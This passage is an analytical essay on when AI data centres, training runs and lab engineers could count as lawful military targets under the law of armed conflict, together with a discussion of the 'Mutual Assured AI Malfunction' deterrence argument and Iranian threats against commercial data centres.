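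The case for attacking a data centre that runs targeting software is clearest when the military is its only customer. According to The Intercept, Microsoft reserves two groups of data centres for the Pentagon, in Iowa and Virginia. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a legal scholar at Harvard, told the publication that such sites are targetable. In an ordinary commercial cloud, work can move between buildings and countries almost without interruption, so an attacker gains less from any one strike and may be acting on outdated information. *Clouds of war*, published by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that military work could end up in neutral countries, which would give an attacker a reason to spread the war there.

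Training is harder to classify. The Intercept reported that Anthropic built Claude partly on 500,000 chips in an $11 billion Amazon data centre in Indiana. Training that finished before the war doesn't make the site a target, because copies of the weights are elsewhere by then and destroying the chips that produced them would not stop any strikes.

A site that is training the *next* Claude could be a target only because of its purpose. An enemy could point to President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, which tells the armed forces to adopt the most advanced models, and argue that military use is certain to follow. But the lab would still have to finish, test and deliver the model, and the military would have to install it, by which time the war might be over. A general model that mostly serves civilians is more like steel than artillery shells, because the army will use some of it but nobody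 can say which part or when.

Fine-tuning for a targeting system, by contrast, might take only days and could improve the following week's strikes. Kalpouzos thinks this could make the facility targetable. The same chips would draw the same power in both cases, so an attacker would need inside information to tell which kind of training was under way.

### Why the staff stay civilians

A building and the people in it have separate legal status. An enemy may bomb a munitions factory but may not hunt down its workers at home, and it has to count the workers it expects to kill when it weighs proportionality. The ICRC's casebook explains that an attacker may deliberately target civilians only when they take a direct part in hostilities. Hickey and colleagues list the ICRC's three conditions, all of which an act must meet:

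- It is likely to harm a side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or damage protected people or objects.
- It causes that harm directly, alone or as part of a coordinated operation.
- Its specific aim is to support one side against the other.

A researcher who finds a better way to train models does not meet the second condition and usually does not meet the third. Many other people have to make decisions before the discovery helps anyone fire a missile.

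The status of engineers who refine models that pick out military targets is contested, according to Hickey and colleagues. The Anthropic engineers reportedly working inside the NSA, and any OpenAI engineers sent to combatant commands, would be closer to direct participation in hostilities than anyone at headquarters. An engineer who repairs a targeting system during an operation so that the next strike can go ahead may well be participating directly, but would lose protection from attack only while doing so. The technology executives whom the US Army commissioned in 2025 would be lawful targets while on active duty, because they would then be soldiers.

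Some of the experts consulted for the ICRC's 2009 guidance wondered whether civilians' protection from attack could hold for those whose knowledge might decide a war, like the nuclear scientists of the Second World War. The prevailing opinion was that it does, but governments don't always respect it. Israel killed at least nine Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, some of them at home. If an enemy believed that three or four people were indispensable to a frontier lab, as jhallard suggests, their civilian status might not keep them safe.

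### Sabotage without a war

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state might attack a rival's AI project long before any war because it thinks waiting is more dangerous. The paper assumes that the first state to get superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could dominate or destroy the others, so they have a strong reason to stop it. They could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly attack a data centre through its networks, and finally bomb it. If every government expects this, none can safely race for superintelligence. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

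The paper presents this as a description of what states can already do, not as a recommendation. It argues that a carefully maintained balance could discourage dangerous projects without escalation. The argument depends little on the target's legal status. Article 52 applies only during armed conflict. In peacetime, the UN Charter forbids bombing another country's data centre except in self-defence, but a government that thought its survival was at stake might do it anyway.

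One objection is that rivals have to see the danger in time. They can photograph a data centre and estimate its power use, but better training methods may leave no visible trace, so they might bomb a harmless project and miss the dangerous one.

Sabotage may also cause only a short delay. Weights are easy to copy, the researchers would probably survive, and the lab could spread its next training run over many sites. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, and some historians think the attack pushed Iraq into a larger and more secret nuclear weapons programme.

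The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also imperfect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas MAIM requires a government to strike first, perhaps against a nuclear-armed country, over a danger its own advisers may dispute. Defenders can answer that secret sabotage is much less provocative than a missile and that governments could agree on warnings and inspections. This makes the lower steps credible, but the threat to bomb is harder to believe because the other side could bomb back.

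Iran's strikes show that a government will attack commercial data centres on thin evidence, but they provide little evidence about mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), since nothing suggests that Iran was trying to stop a superintelligence project. The closest case came on 3 April, when Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened OpenAI's $30 billion Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that they would attack it if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants. They chose the campus because its value made the threat a deterrent, not because of what OpenAI planned to train there.

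### What an enemy's opinion is worth

On 31 March the Guards threatened 18 companies that they accused of supplying data for assassinations. The list that IntelliNews published includes Palantir, but also Tesla and the bank JP Morgan. Anthropic isn't on it, even though the American military was reportedly using its model to help choose targets, so the list was a poor guide to which AI lab was closest to the fighting.

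An enemy's view of a lab is a poor indicator that the lab has become a military site, because enemies choose targets for many other reasons. RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf and disrupt daily life there, as well as to test or weaken military capabilities. Under MAIM, a lab could be at level 0 on all six criteria and still be the first target, because its rivals would care about what it was building, not who was in charge. Companies' own statements should also be given less weight in wartime. Hickey and colleagues, lawyers who advise such companies, recommend that they publicise the civilian nature of their facilities.

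An accusation is more credible if it includes details others can check, such as a contract number, a military unit or a server address, because readers would then not have to trust whoever published it.

An enemy's claim that a lab is a military site can, however, help to make it one. Moffet and Travers want governments to physically separate military from civilian computing, which would protect civilians and make it easier for outsiders to see which buildings serve the armed forces. A frightened government might instead put soldiers and air defences around its labs' main data centres. If officers then decided who could enter, the lab would lose some control over its own weights and be closer to a military site than when the enemy made the claim.

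Anthropic scores 1 for custody of model weights because of Claude's reported use in Maven. The Department of War, a military body, used a copy it had obtained through agreements Anthropic chose to make, and Anthropic kept its own copy. The case for a 2 would be convincing if Anthropic had tried to withdraw the model and officials had stopped it. The strongest evidence for a 2 is that the Department kept using Claude in a war after breaking with the company, but Amodei had offered to help with the transition.
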